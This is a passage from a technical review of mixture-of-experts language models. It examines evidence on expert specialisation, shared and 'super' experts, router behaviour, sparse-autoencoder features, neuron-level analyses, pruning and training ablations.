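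The shares may also be too high. The researchers say they used the router's scores for all experts, including those it did not pick. But Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, a study of removing experts from trained models, point out that the chosen experts' scores in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite sum to well under one. The unchosen experts should therefore hold a good part of the total, which would put the committees' shares below the baseline instead of above it. The figures seem to come from the chosen experts alone, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. If the six chosen experts held half of the router's total score, the committee in layer 19 would have about 35% of it, not 70.5%.

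The agreement between domains remains, since the router picked nearly the same experts for law as for chemistry at the point where the researchers recorded routing.

### Does the last token explain the agreement?

By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. They do not print their prompts, but the usual MMLU prompt gives a question and four options and ends with "Answer:". If theirs did too, the last token was always the colon, and the model's task at that point was always to produce one of four letters. The router might well pick the same experts for this task whatever the subject.

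This explanation fits a result in the appendix, where all nine domains had the same top six experts in layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Early layers have had little opportunity to bring in information from the rest of the question, so their routing depends largely on the token itself. An identical last token would therefore produce the same top six in every domain.

However, identical tokens are not always routed identically. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compared places where a model emitted the same token and found that the experts involved still differed with the task, the model's preceding output and its level of reasoning effort. The subject of an MMLU question could therefore have affected routing at the last token. Its small effect there is a real finding about that position, but it is little evidence about the rest of the prompt.

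*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* raises a related objection, that committees may reflect syntax common to short benchmark prompts. It reports that prompts with unrelated meanings could activate nearly the same experts while the model read them, but different experts once it began to write.

### A check on web text

The researchers repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on C4, a collection of web pages, to show that committees do not depend on the multiple-choice format. They took 1,000 texts in ten languages, truncated them to 512 tokens, and used four groups of languages as the domains. Web pages end in many different ways, although often with a full stop, so an identical last token is a less likely explanation for the agreement. The committees were again small, with one to four members, and received between 12% and 66% of the routing mass.

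But the C4 and MMLU committees were mostly different. Across the 14 layers for which the researchers report C4 results, only eight of the 28 committee members also belong to the MMLU committee for the same layer. In layer 19, expert 4 is the only one of the four to appear on both. Random selection would give about one match in total, so a few experts may be heavily used on all sorts of text. Still, most members differ between web pages and exam questions, whereas a general core should stay much the same.

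The committee also depends on how many experts the router picks. When the researchers changed this number in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members stayed on the committee, and at 12 or 16 fewer than 30% did. They conclude that the core can partly reorganise. This reading is generous, because most members ranked around second to fourth on average, so six picks should still have been enough to include them.

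### Can such a core coexist with load balancing?

If layer 19 behaved the same way on all text, each of its four committee members would have to run on nearly every token, unless its weight was unusually large whenever it ran. Load balancing pushes routing, though only weakly, towards an even spread, in which each expert would run on 9.4% of the tokens.

The conflict disappears if the concentration occurs mainly at the last token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, note that load balancing depends only on aggregate routing statistics. It therefore limits how many tokens an expert receives, but not which ones. If prompts are 100 tokens long, the same six experts could handle the last token of every prompt, and this would be only about a tenth of the tokens each would receive under even routing. The router could then spread the other 99 tokens of each prompt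 over the whole pool.

Experts are probably used unevenly on ordinary text as well. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) reports that trained models use their experts very unequally despite balancing, which makes it possible to remove some of them with little loss in performance. But the less-used experts still contribute. The committee study describes most of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts as "functionally underutilized", whereas Ali and colleagues found that removing half of the routed experts in every layer lowered the model's average score on nine benchmarks from 67.2 to 61.2. With three quarters removed, the score fell to 51.8. Both results used the most favourable of their methods for rerouting the tokens.

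Recording the router's choices on every token in each domain would show how large the core is. If the last-token explanation is right, the committees should shrink or change.

### Do committee members handle grammar and reasoning?

The researchers infer what committees do from a case study of OLMoE and Qwen3. They made a grid of committee members and common tokens, and marked a cell when a token repeatedly activated an expert in at least three domains. Question marks and words such as "Which", "What" and "Suppose" went to the same few committee members, as did "the", "a" and "in". Chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. The researchers conclude that committees control reasoning and syntax while other experts supply domain knowledge.

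The three-domain rule makes this result hard to avoid. "The" occurs in every domain and can easily meet the rule, but an enzyme's name occurs in only one or two, so it cannot qualify even if the router always sends it to the same expert. The grid also leaves out experts that are not on a committee, some of which may handle "the" just as reliably. An expert that processes the word "Suppose" does not necessarily control reasoning, since it might only encode the word's type. The case study also omits DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts, so it cannot show whether routed experts process grammar when shared experts are available to do so.

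### The masking test

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the researchers suppressed the committee in one layer at a time, rescaled the router's remaining weights, and tested the model on MMLU.

| Layer with committee suppressed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

In the eight other layers they tested, the correct share fell to between 0.04 and 0.19. These effects are very large, especially since the committee in layer 10 is just one of the model's 1,664 routed experts.

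The effects are suspiciously large. With the committee in layer 26 suppressed, the model still answered 62% of the questions but got only about 5% of those right. Losing knowledge or reasoning ability should push a model towards the 25% expected from guessing among four options, not far below it. The intervention more likely disrupted how the model writes its answers, or how the researchers' scoring extracts them. The starting score is also low. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, measured the same model at 55% on MMLU, and its score stayed there when they removed two experts at random.

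Rescaling the gates may have caused some of the fall of 27 to 36 points. DeepSeek trained this router without rescaling the chosen gates, so later layers learned to work with routed outputs of a certain size. Ali and colleagues give the example of a router that scores four experts at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and picks two. If the top expert is removed, the next two would normally get gates of 0.3 and 0.2, but rescaling the remaining scores raises these to 0.5 and 0.33. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, rescaling lowered the score by 0.8 points when they removed a quarter of the experts, and by 8.5 points when they removed three quarters. It therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole fall on its own. But suppressing a committee with most of the routing mass would inflate the other gates much more than removing seldom-used experts does.

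The researchers concede that they did not compare their results with masking random experts, or non-committee experts that the router picks equally often. Without this control, it is unclear whether masking a committee does harm because committees have a special role or because the router uses those experts heavily. Layer 10 would be a good place to run the control, because the router also picks five experts outside the committee there for every token, and the researchers could mask the ones it picks most often, one at a time. They would also need to report the damage for each domain, since an average over all of MMLU does not show whether a committee matters equally for all subjects.

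### Super experts

Su and colleagues identified another small group of routed experts that matter for every kind of text, which they call super experts. An expert qualifies if its largest output is in the top 0.5% of all experts and exceeds a tenth of the highest value in the model, and if it is in a layer where unusually large values first enter the residual stream. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts, whose largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430. The next expert's largest output was 63.5.

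Super experts help direct attention to the first token. An attention head distributes weights that sum to one over the tokens it can read, so it has to attend to something even when no token is useful to it. Trained transformers often direct this spare attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In the models Su and colleagues studied, the router gives super experts very high scores on this token. The super experts add huge values to its residual stream, which persist through later layers. The rescaling step before attention then shrinks the token's other values, so heads can attend strongly to it without taking in much information. Removing Qwen3's super experts cut the attention the sink received by about 90%.

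The removal also did great damage to performance, as these scores show. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Super experts removed | Average over nine benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 89.6 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 37.8 → 9.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 57.3 → 24.3 |

Unlike the committee study, this one has controls. Removing the same number of random experts changed the averages by less than 0.2 points, even when the random experts came from the same layers. The same super experts appeared with English and Chinese text, mathematics and code.

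Super experts do the same job whatever the subject, so in one sense they are as general as an expert can be, but that job appears to be numerical. Su and colleagues traced the extreme outputs in Qwen3 to a single weight in each of its three super experts, and all three weights feed the same coordinate of the residual stream. Removing just these weights made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text, even though three weights cannot store grammar or common knowledge. Dense models behave the same way when they lose a few such weights, so the mechanism does not depend on having experts.

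Su and colleagues go further and say that a model without super experts loses its ability to reason. When they removed ten from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, its average score on five difficult benchmarks fell from 75.6 to 1.8, as it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. But the model could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. If removing the super experts broke the model's attention in a way that ruined long answers, that would explain both results, even if no reasoning takes place inside those experts.

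Super experts differ from the standing committee. They stand out for the size of their outputs, and some are rarely active, although *The Illusion of Specialization* describes them as disproportionately active. When Ali and colleagues removed the least-used half of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they had to keep one super expert because the model collapsed without it. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) likewise found that removing little-used experts sometimes removed super experts. An expert that mainly processes the first token of a text is little used afterwards, which is also how its high scores can survive load balancing, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports they do. If the two studies number layers alike, none of the five super experts in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite belongs to its layer's committee. Selecting experts by routing mass can therefore miss one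 that the whole model depends on.

Shared experts can also have this numerical role. Five of the ten super experts in DeepSeek-R1 are shared experts, although each layer has only one shared expert and 256 routed ones. Disturbed attention could therefore have caused some of the damage Dai and colleagues saw when they switched off a shared expert in their smaller model.

### What a routed core would mean for the designers' claim

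If a core of routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ran on most tokens of every subject, that would count against the prediction that shared experts free the routed ones to specialise. The routed experts would still be doing general work even though the model has two shared experts for it. The shared experts might be too small to hold everything needed to process all text.

But a general core would fit the redundancy argument quite well, because a routed expert that runs on nearly every token is effectively a shared expert. Finding such a core in OLMoE or Qwen3 would make a reserved expert seem less necessary, although the reason for wanting one would still be sound.

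To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to train the same model with and without shared experts and record routing on every token. If the designers are right, the model with shared experts should have a smaller routed core. Comparing the committee study's three models cannot replace this experiment, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has the largest committee share, also has a router that picks six experts instead of eight. That difference alone raises each selected expert's share under an equal split from 12.5% to 16.7%.

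## The view that experts divide features and operations, not subjects

On the third view, an expert responds to many small patterns, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or words for injuries, which need not belong to one subject. If so, it is a mistake to sort experts into generalists and subject specialists. The first two views both do this, though they disagree about which experts do general work.

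Doubts that experts specialise by subject go back at least to 2024. Mixtral's developers looked at which experts processed text from different sources, found no obvious pattern by topic, and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely. The developers of OpenMoE, another early open model, reported that routing depended mainly on the token itself, regardless of context. These findings may not hold for other models. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* attributes Mixtral's result to "sparse upcycling", which means building the experts from an already trained dense network, and OpenMoE's to insufficient training. The paper also compares the experts that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used for the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The experts overlapped heavily in the first layer but less in later ones, where the residual stream carries more context.

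### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

To test the third view, researchers need a list of the small patterns. *RouterInterp* obtains one from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained separately on a model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder turns a vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, in which only a few entries are not zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

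$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because the autoencoder can use only a few entries for each vector, an entry often represents one recognisable pattern, which researchers call a feature. The autoencoders for OLMoE, whose residual stream has 2,048 numbers, had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. Those for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072, with 64 or 128 active.

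The features predict routing quite well. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from a token's active features whether the router would pick a given expert. They measured accuracy with F1, which is high only if most predicted picks are right and the classifier finds most of the actual picks. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers reached 0.73, against 0.30 for predictions from the token alone. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the figures were 0.74 and 0.56, so the token alone predicts much of OLMoE's routing. When the researchers kept only one feature per token in gpt-oss-20b, F1 fell to 0.19, which suggests that the router responds to several features at once. But the method depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder misses about a fifth of the variation, F1 was only 0.44.

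### How many subjects does one expert cover?

Text contains far more small patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to take many of them. *RouterInterp* contrasts two ways this could go. Under *domain specialisation*, an expert takes related patterns. One expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, which together make up medicine. Under *superposed specialisation*, it takes patterns that have little to do with one another. The researchers tested the two hypotheses as follows:

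1. They estimated how much each feature helps each expert to get picked, by approximating how far removing the feature would lower the expert's score relative to the cutoff.
2. They assigned each feature to at most one expert and kept the 20 strongest for each.
3. A language model described each feature from the texts that activate it most, and the researchers sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.
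4. They counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

If every expert covered one coherent domain, the count would be 1. If the features fell into 50 equally large clusters at random, the expected count would be

$$50\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6.$$

The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Both values lie about a third of the way from the value expected by chance to the value for a single domain, so the features of one expert are somewhat related but still cover many topics. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and blisters, to notation in code and legal citations, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

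I think the count makes the two hypotheses look further apart than they are. A broad subject such as medicine would probably cover several of the 50 clusters, so domain specialisation does not really predict a count of 1. The count expected by chance is probably also below 16.6, because two features are more likely to share a cluster when the clusters differ in size. If it were nearer 12, the experts would hardly differ from random collections of features. Assigning each feature to only one expert may also raise some experts' counts. If two experts both handled medicine, the stronger one would take most of the medical features and leave the other with a more mixed set. Shuffling the selected features among the experts and counting again would give a better baseline for chance.

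A second test does not depend on descriptions of features. The researchers ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile, such as GitHub, arXiv and PubMed, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert $E$ and source $u$, they calculated $p(u \mid E)/p(u)$, the share of the expert's tokens that came from the source, divided by the source's share of all tokens. An expert dedicated to one source would have a ratio far above 1 for that source and near 0 for the others. A few experts had high ratios for GitHub or arXiv, but most ratios were close to 1 in all three layers tested. This is good evidence that few experts in gpt-oss-20b are reserved for a broad type of text. The test does not show whether experts divide narrower subjects, which can occur in several sources.

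### Why unrelated features might share an expert

*RouterInterp* gives interference as one reason to expect superposed specialisation. If two features are active on the same token and use the same hidden units, their effects mix and the expert cannot easily treat them separately. Features that rarely occur together can share units with little interference, so one expert can reasonably handle both bruises and diodes. But the redundancy argument of Dai and colleagues also applies on this smaller scale, and it favours keeping related features together because they need some of the same processing. Experts that are only partly coherent would fit a compromise between these two pressures.

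The other reason is load balancing. A small training batch may contain text on only a few subjects, yet the penalty pushes the router to spread the batch's tokens over all the experts. Tokens from one subject then have to go to many experts. This reason seems weak for OLMoE if balancing applies to the whole batch, because its batches have 4 million tokens, enough for about a thousand texts of 4,000 tokens each. The reason is stronger where developers balance the load within small slices of a batch. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* cites an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which models trained this way used the same experts for every topic.

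The form of the router makes it easy for unrelated features to share an expert. Suppose two such features point in perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$, each of length 1. A router vector $e_i = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ gives a score of 0.71 to a token with either feature. If the vector combined ten such features equally, each would still add 0.32 to the expert's score.

The geometric account proves a limit in the other direction, that similar vectors must get similar scores. Write $P$ for the matrix of all router vectors and $\Pi$ for the operation that keeps only the main directions in which the model's vectors vary. Then for two tokens with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$,

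$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \;\le\; \|P\Pi\| \cdot \|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \text{a small remainder}.$$

The researchers conclude that similarity between vectors is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar use of experts. The inequality supports only the claim that it is sufficient. When they plotted pairs of tokens from five models, similar vectors always had similar scores, but very different vectors sometimes did too. The geometric account is therefore consistent with unrelated features ending up in the same expert.

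Suppose every token's vector is $\mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi_i$ is particular to each. If $\mu$ raised one expert's score more than the others', that expert would receive too many tokens. In a simplified model of load balancing, the best router therefore ensures that $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score and doesn't affect which experts run. Load balancing thus discourages routed experts, but not shared ones, from handling what all tokens have in common, and so works against a standing committee.

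The evidence that real routers do this is mixed. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, tokens' vectors become more alike, and the router largely ignores the direction they share. Trinity-Mini's router, which its developers balanced without a penalty, does not. But Trinity-Mini's vectors also don't become more alike with depth, and its developers used a different optimiser, so the penalty may not explain the difference.

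### Experts as specialists in small tasks

Experts might also specialise in an operation rather than a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. "LaTeX" would be a poor description of that expert, even though it works only in LaTeX, because it performs a single operation there. Such an operation might also connect inputs that look unrelated. Closing a bracket in code and closing a quotation in a novel both require keeping track of something left open, although descriptions of the two would fall into different clusters. *RouterInterp* does not settle whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the need for similar processing.

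Herbst and colleagues first tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts from one or a few neurons in 12 models. One neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, whereas dense models needed more. The classifier did better on OLMoE than on the dense OLMo-7B, even though OLMo-7B uses seven times as many parameters on each token. They infer that sparse routing reduces the mixing of concepts within neurons, and that a whole expert can therefore be described as a unit.

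I am cautious about the comparison with dense models. For each concept, the researchers reported the best layer of a dense model and the best expert of an MoE model. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so the best expert will tend to look better simply because it was picked from more candidates, unless the researchers made their picks on separate data. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens.

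To describe experts, Herbst and colleagues collected the passages on which an expert writes most strongly to the residual stream and asked a language model what they had in common. They report F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts. However, they tested the descriptions on equal numbers of strongly activating and unrelated passages, where always answering "active" would score 0.67. *RouterInterp* tested the same kind of description on a sample in which only 15% of passages used the expert. The scores fell to 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE, and 19% of the descriptions in OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero. Descriptions that combined many features did better, at 0.49 and 0.60. This suggests that a label such as "closes brackets in LaTeX" often captures what an expert does when it is most active but misses much of what it does otherwise.

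### What experts contribute to the output

The router's choices show when an expert runs, but not how much it adds. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured contributions by training sparse autoencoders on the output of MoE layers instead of their input. If expert $j$ has gate $g_j$ and output $u_j$, the strength of an active feature $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_j g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i,$$

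where $w_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the autoencoder. Every expert's contribution to the feature is one term of the sum, so the division between experts is exact.

They studied three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 routed experts per layer and no shared ones, using about a million features for each layer. Contributions were much more concentrated than gates. In layer 30, the largest gate on a token averaged 0.23, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. They called an expert dominant for a feature if it supplied at least a fifth of the positive contributions on average. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and about 40% of expert pairs had no feature that both dominated.

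For most experts, the features they dominated centred on a few themes. Layer 30 has an expert for Java and Android, another for front-end web code, and a third for geography and weather. Geometry belongs to a different expert from arithmetic and polynomials. These themes are still subjects, though narrower than "code" or "mathematics", so they count against the strongest form of the third view, that subject doesn't matter at all.

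The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with an expert that responds to both bruises and diodes. The router may send an expert many kinds of tokens while the expert contributes strongly on only a few of them. The models also differ. gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts per layer, so each has to handle more patterns. A sparse autoencoder with a million features might also learn a separate version of the same pattern for each expert that writes it, making contributions look more concentrated than they are.

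The same method could directly test the designers' claim that shared experts do the general work, because a shared expert's output is one more term in the sum. If the claim is right, shared experts should contribute most to the features that are active in every subject, and routed experts should contribute most to the narrow ones.

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, also found that contributions were concentrated, in a model that does have shared experts. The model was DeepSeekMoE 16B, whose router picks six experts for each token. Only a few of the routed experts showed much preference for any type of text. In each layer, the researchers compared the residual stream plus the top routed expert's output with the residual stream plus the output of all six. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95, where 1 means the same direction, and decoding them into words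 gave nearly the same next-token predictions. They conclude that one of the six experts makes most of the contribution.

The similarity is weak evidence for this, because both vectors contain the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream has length 1, and two experts' outputs, each of length $\varepsilon$, are perpendicular to it and to each other. After adding the residual stream to each, the cosine similarity is

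$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

which is 0.95 for $\varepsilon = 0.23$. Two outputs with nothing in common would pass the test as long as they were about a quarter as long as the residual stream. Leaving the stream out would give a fairer comparison.

A better sign is that perplexity rose by only about 5% when the model used one routed expert instead of six. This is consistent with runs on Qwen1.5-MoE, in which the shared expert and the top routed expert together recalled facts almost as well as the full model. However, neither result shows that the top routed expert specialises in a subject, and in both cases the shared experts may be compensating for the missing ones.

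### Neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues looked inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, asked whether subjects use different neurons even where they use the same experts. They examined six models on nine groups of text covering conversation, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. All but code appeared in two formats, free text and multiple choice. They measured a neuron's importance for a group by the size of what it adds to the residual stream:

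$$I = \|w\|\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \big(p_t\,a_t\big)^2},$$

where $w$ is the vector the neuron writes, $a_t$ is its activation on token $t$, and $p_t$ is the gate value of its expert. In each layer they selected the top 6.25% of routed neurons for each group.

Two separate samples of the same group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Two different groups shared only 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random sets. Differences in vocabulary explain little of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap. It was still 37–43 percentage points when the researchers measured importance only on the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every sample. Format also matters, as free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared about 35% of their neurons. But the gap remained at least 40 points when the researchers compared subjects within one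 format.

Routing explains only part of the pattern. A neuron can matter only when its expert runs, but two subjects often use different neurons of the same expert. If routing explained everything, the same neurons would rank highest within an expert for every subject, and different groups could share up to 29–49% of their neurons. The actual overlap was well below this in all six models. I find this the clearest evidence that an expert is too large a unit for describing specialisation.

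Individual experts serve several groups but favour some over others. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons selected for just one group and called an expert "enriched" for that group if it held more of them than its overall numbers would predict. On average, between 13% and 23% of experts were enriched for a given group, and they held 66–83% of its exclusive neurons. With nine groups, the average expert was therefore enriched for between 1.2 and 2.1 of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a group received 40% of the router's picks on that group's text and still received 14% on the rest.

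Subjects are not neatly separated at the level of neurons either. Only 28–40% of a group's selected neurons were exclusive to it, so most also mattered for at least one other group. A large contribution isn't necessarily useful, so the researchers tested the effect of switching off the 10% of neurons most important for conversational text. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense with two options per question, fell from 70% to 51%, close to guessing. When they instead switched off the same number of neurons that mattered least overall, the score was 72%. The model needs the selected neurons for this task, but many of them also matter for other groups, so some of the drop may come from losing functions that are not specific to conversation.

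### How the division changes in training

The relative importance of neurons keeps changing during pre-training even when experts seem settled. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive checkpoints and calculated the correlation between neighbouring rankings, where 1 means no change. For OLMoE, the median was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for whole experts. Small changes added up, and the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34. Between many neighbouring checkpoints, the router sent almost the same share of tokens to each expert, so the neurons were reorganising within experts. This weakens the inference that experts have settled when routing stabilises early in training, because they may still be changing what they do.

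Post-training, in which developers turn the trained model into an assistant, changed the rankings much less. The median correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.997–0.998 in OLMoE and Instella, an open model family. Most of the change came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, where the correlation was 0.97 in OLMoE and only 0.85 in Instella, about as low as between neighbouring pre-training checkpoints of OpenMoE (0.84). The later stages, including training on preferences between answers, barely changed the rankings.

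Preference training may still substantially change what the model computes, because the correlation compares only the size of neurons' contributions. Training could change the direction in which an important neuron writes without affecting its rank. The result does suggest that later post-training mostly uses neurons that are already important instead of making others important.

### Pruning by neuron instead of by expert

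Zhou and colleagues also used their scores to shrink the six models. They kept the most important neurons across all routed experts and did not change the shared experts or routers. Models that kept 75% of the routed neurons retained 91–98% of their performance under the simpler of two selection rules. At 50%, four of the models retained 83–88%, but Qwen3-30B-A3B retained only 61% and GLM-4.7-Flash 66%. Halving the neurons cut memory use by 36–43% and made prompt processing 17–39% faster.

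Pruning neurons did not always work better than REAP, an existing method that removes whole experts. On GLM-4.7-Flash, at 75% pruning, a variant of neuron pruning that balances the domains scored 2.9 points higher than REAP on average over 11 tasks. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 50% pruning, REAP retained 77% of performance, more than either rule for pruning neurons. If neurons were simply the right unit and experts the wrong one, we would expect neuron pruning to have a more consistent advantage.

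The choice of text for scoring the neurons greatly affected programming performance. When the researchers selected half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's neurons using all eleven of their text groups, the model solved 4% of the programming problems in MBPP and under 1% of those in HumanEval. When they used only the five free-text groups, it solved 67% and 63%. Whether half the neurons are enough for programming therefore depends on which half remains. Both sets of text included code, so the difference probably has as much to do with writing free text as with the subject.

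### Do models with shared experts route more by subject?

If shared experts free the routed ones to specialise in subjects, models with shared experts should route different subjects to different experts more clearly than models without them. The six models allow a rough test. Qwen1.5-MoE has a shared expert, while OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B have none. GLM-4.7-Flash and the two newer Qwen models probably have one too, but the test should also cover the case where they don't.

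Zhou and colleagues identified the experts enriched for a group on one sample of text, then measured the dispatch gap on another. The gap is those experts' share of the router's picks on that group's text minus their average share on the other groups' text. This raw gap is partly circular. Neurons gain importance when their expert receives more tokens, so experts count as enriched partly because the router sends them more of that group's tokens. Zhou and colleagues also calculated an adjusted version, in which they scored neurons by their contribution per token received.

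| Model | Shared expert | Experts picked | Raw gap (points) | Adjusted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | 8 of 128 | 26.01 | 12.50 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Probably | 8 of 256 | 20.71 | 15.40 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Probably | 4 of 64 | 19.61 | 13.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Probably | 8 of 256 | 19.19 | 15.03 |
| OLMoE | No | 8 of 64 | 13.51 | 6.58 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Yes | 4 of 60 | 3.65 | 1.93 |

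The prediction fails on the raw gap, which averages 15.8 points in models with shared experts and 19.8 in those without, counting the three "probably" models as having them. If those three have none, the difference is even larger. The adjusted gap slightly favours the prediction, averaging 11.6 points with shared experts and 9.5 without, but only if the three uncertain models have them. Otherwise Qwen1.5-MoE is the only model with shared experts, and its gap is the smallest of all. The comparison therefore gives the designers' claim no consistent support.

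It can't refute the claim either, because the models differ in too many other ways. They have between 60 and 256 routed experts per layer, of different sizes, and were trained on different data. The two models with the smallest adjusted gaps, OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, are also the only ones that do not rescale the chosen gates to sum to one. Alibaba built Qwen1.5-MoE from a trained dense model, and Mixtral's developers apparently built theirs the same way. Experts that start out alike may stay less specialised. The measure also leaves out the shared experts, and it would not detect routed experts that specialised in small operations instead of subjects.

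In Qwen1.5-MoE, the only one of the six models that certainly has a shared expert, subjects differ mainly in which neurons they use inside the routed experts, and much less in which experts they use. Its neurons distinguish subjects almost as clearly as those of the other models. Samples from the same group shared 58% of their important neurons and samples from different groups shared 15%, a difference of 43 points, compared with 47–51 in the other five. But its router sends nearly the same share of picks to an enriched expert whatever the subject.

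## Whether models train better with a shared expert

If general computation needs a dedicated component, a model trained without a shared expert should perform worse than one trained with a shared expert, given the same data and compute. This is a fairer test than switching off the shared expert in a trained model, because a model that never had one can learn to work without it.

In most of these comparisons, researchers start from a model whose router picks $k$ of $n$ experts, make one expert process every token, and let the router pick $k-1$ of the other $n-1$. Total parameters, active parameters and computation per token stay the same.

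### Swapping one expert

Dai and colleagues made this swap in GShard, whose router picks 2 of 16 experts. The model did better on most of their benchmarks when one of the 16 was shared. This supports the designers' claim, but they tested it where it should hold most easily, since the redundancy argument is strongest when the router picks only one or two experts.

The researchers then split the experts into smaller ones and kept a shared expert in every version. They did not train a model with 64 small experts and no shared expert, so their ablation can't show whether sharing still helps in the design DeepSeek adopted.

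DeepSeekMoE tested models in which one, two or four of the 64 experts were shared. Their losses on the Pile were 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811, respectively. These differ by at most 0.005, even though half of the expert parameters that run on a token are shared in the model with four shared experts. By comparison, the whole redesign from GShard to DeepSeekMoE lowered the loss by 0.059.

*OLMoE* (2024) tests the swap with smaller experts, comparing a router that picks 4 of 32 experts with one shared expert plus 3 of 31. The two models performed similarly, but the shared version was slightly worse, so the final OLMoE design has no shared expert. The paper attributes the result to less flexible routing, since sharing reduces the number of possible expert combinations in a layer from 35,960 to 4,495.

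This explanation is doubtful, because other results suggest that the number of combinations matters little once it is large. When the same developers went from 4 of 32 experts to 8 of 64, the combinations increased more than 100,000-fold, but benchmark scores rose by only 1–2%. In DeepSeek's test, going from one shared expert to four cut the combinations from about 553 million to 487,635 and raised the loss by 0.003. OLMoE's developers may still be right that the lost flexibility cancelled out a benefit from sharing, but neither experiment measures the two effects separately.

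OLMoE's developers do see merit in experts that run often or always, but they would prefer the model to learn which experts these are. They note that load balancing hinders this. Removing the load-balancing penalty did not solve the problem. In the first layer of a model trained without it, the router initially sent every token to one expert and later began to use a second, while the rest stayed almost unused. The model also had a higher loss than one trained with the penalty.

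### Two thousand small models

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of runs. The team, a different one from the group that tested factual recall in Qwen1.5-MoE, trained over 2,000 models with roughly 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. They call shared experts "generalists" and tested them at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the size of a standard feed-forward network.

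To keep computation equal, they required the active experts to add up to one standard network. If the shared expert has relative size $g_s$ and the router picks $k$ experts of size $g$, then

$$g_s + k\,g = 1.$$

A shared expert of size 1/8 leaves room for seven routed experts of the same size. The tests mostly used the expert sizes and numbers that had worked best without a shared expert. In every setting tested, adding a shared expert gave a comparable or slightly worse loss.

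The paper describes this result inconsistently. Its abstract lists shared experts among the choices that have small effects, but its introduction says that generalists "consistently hurt". The detailed results support the milder wording, because the paper describes some of them as "comparable". Small differences could still be real, since the loss hardly varied across runs with five random seeds.

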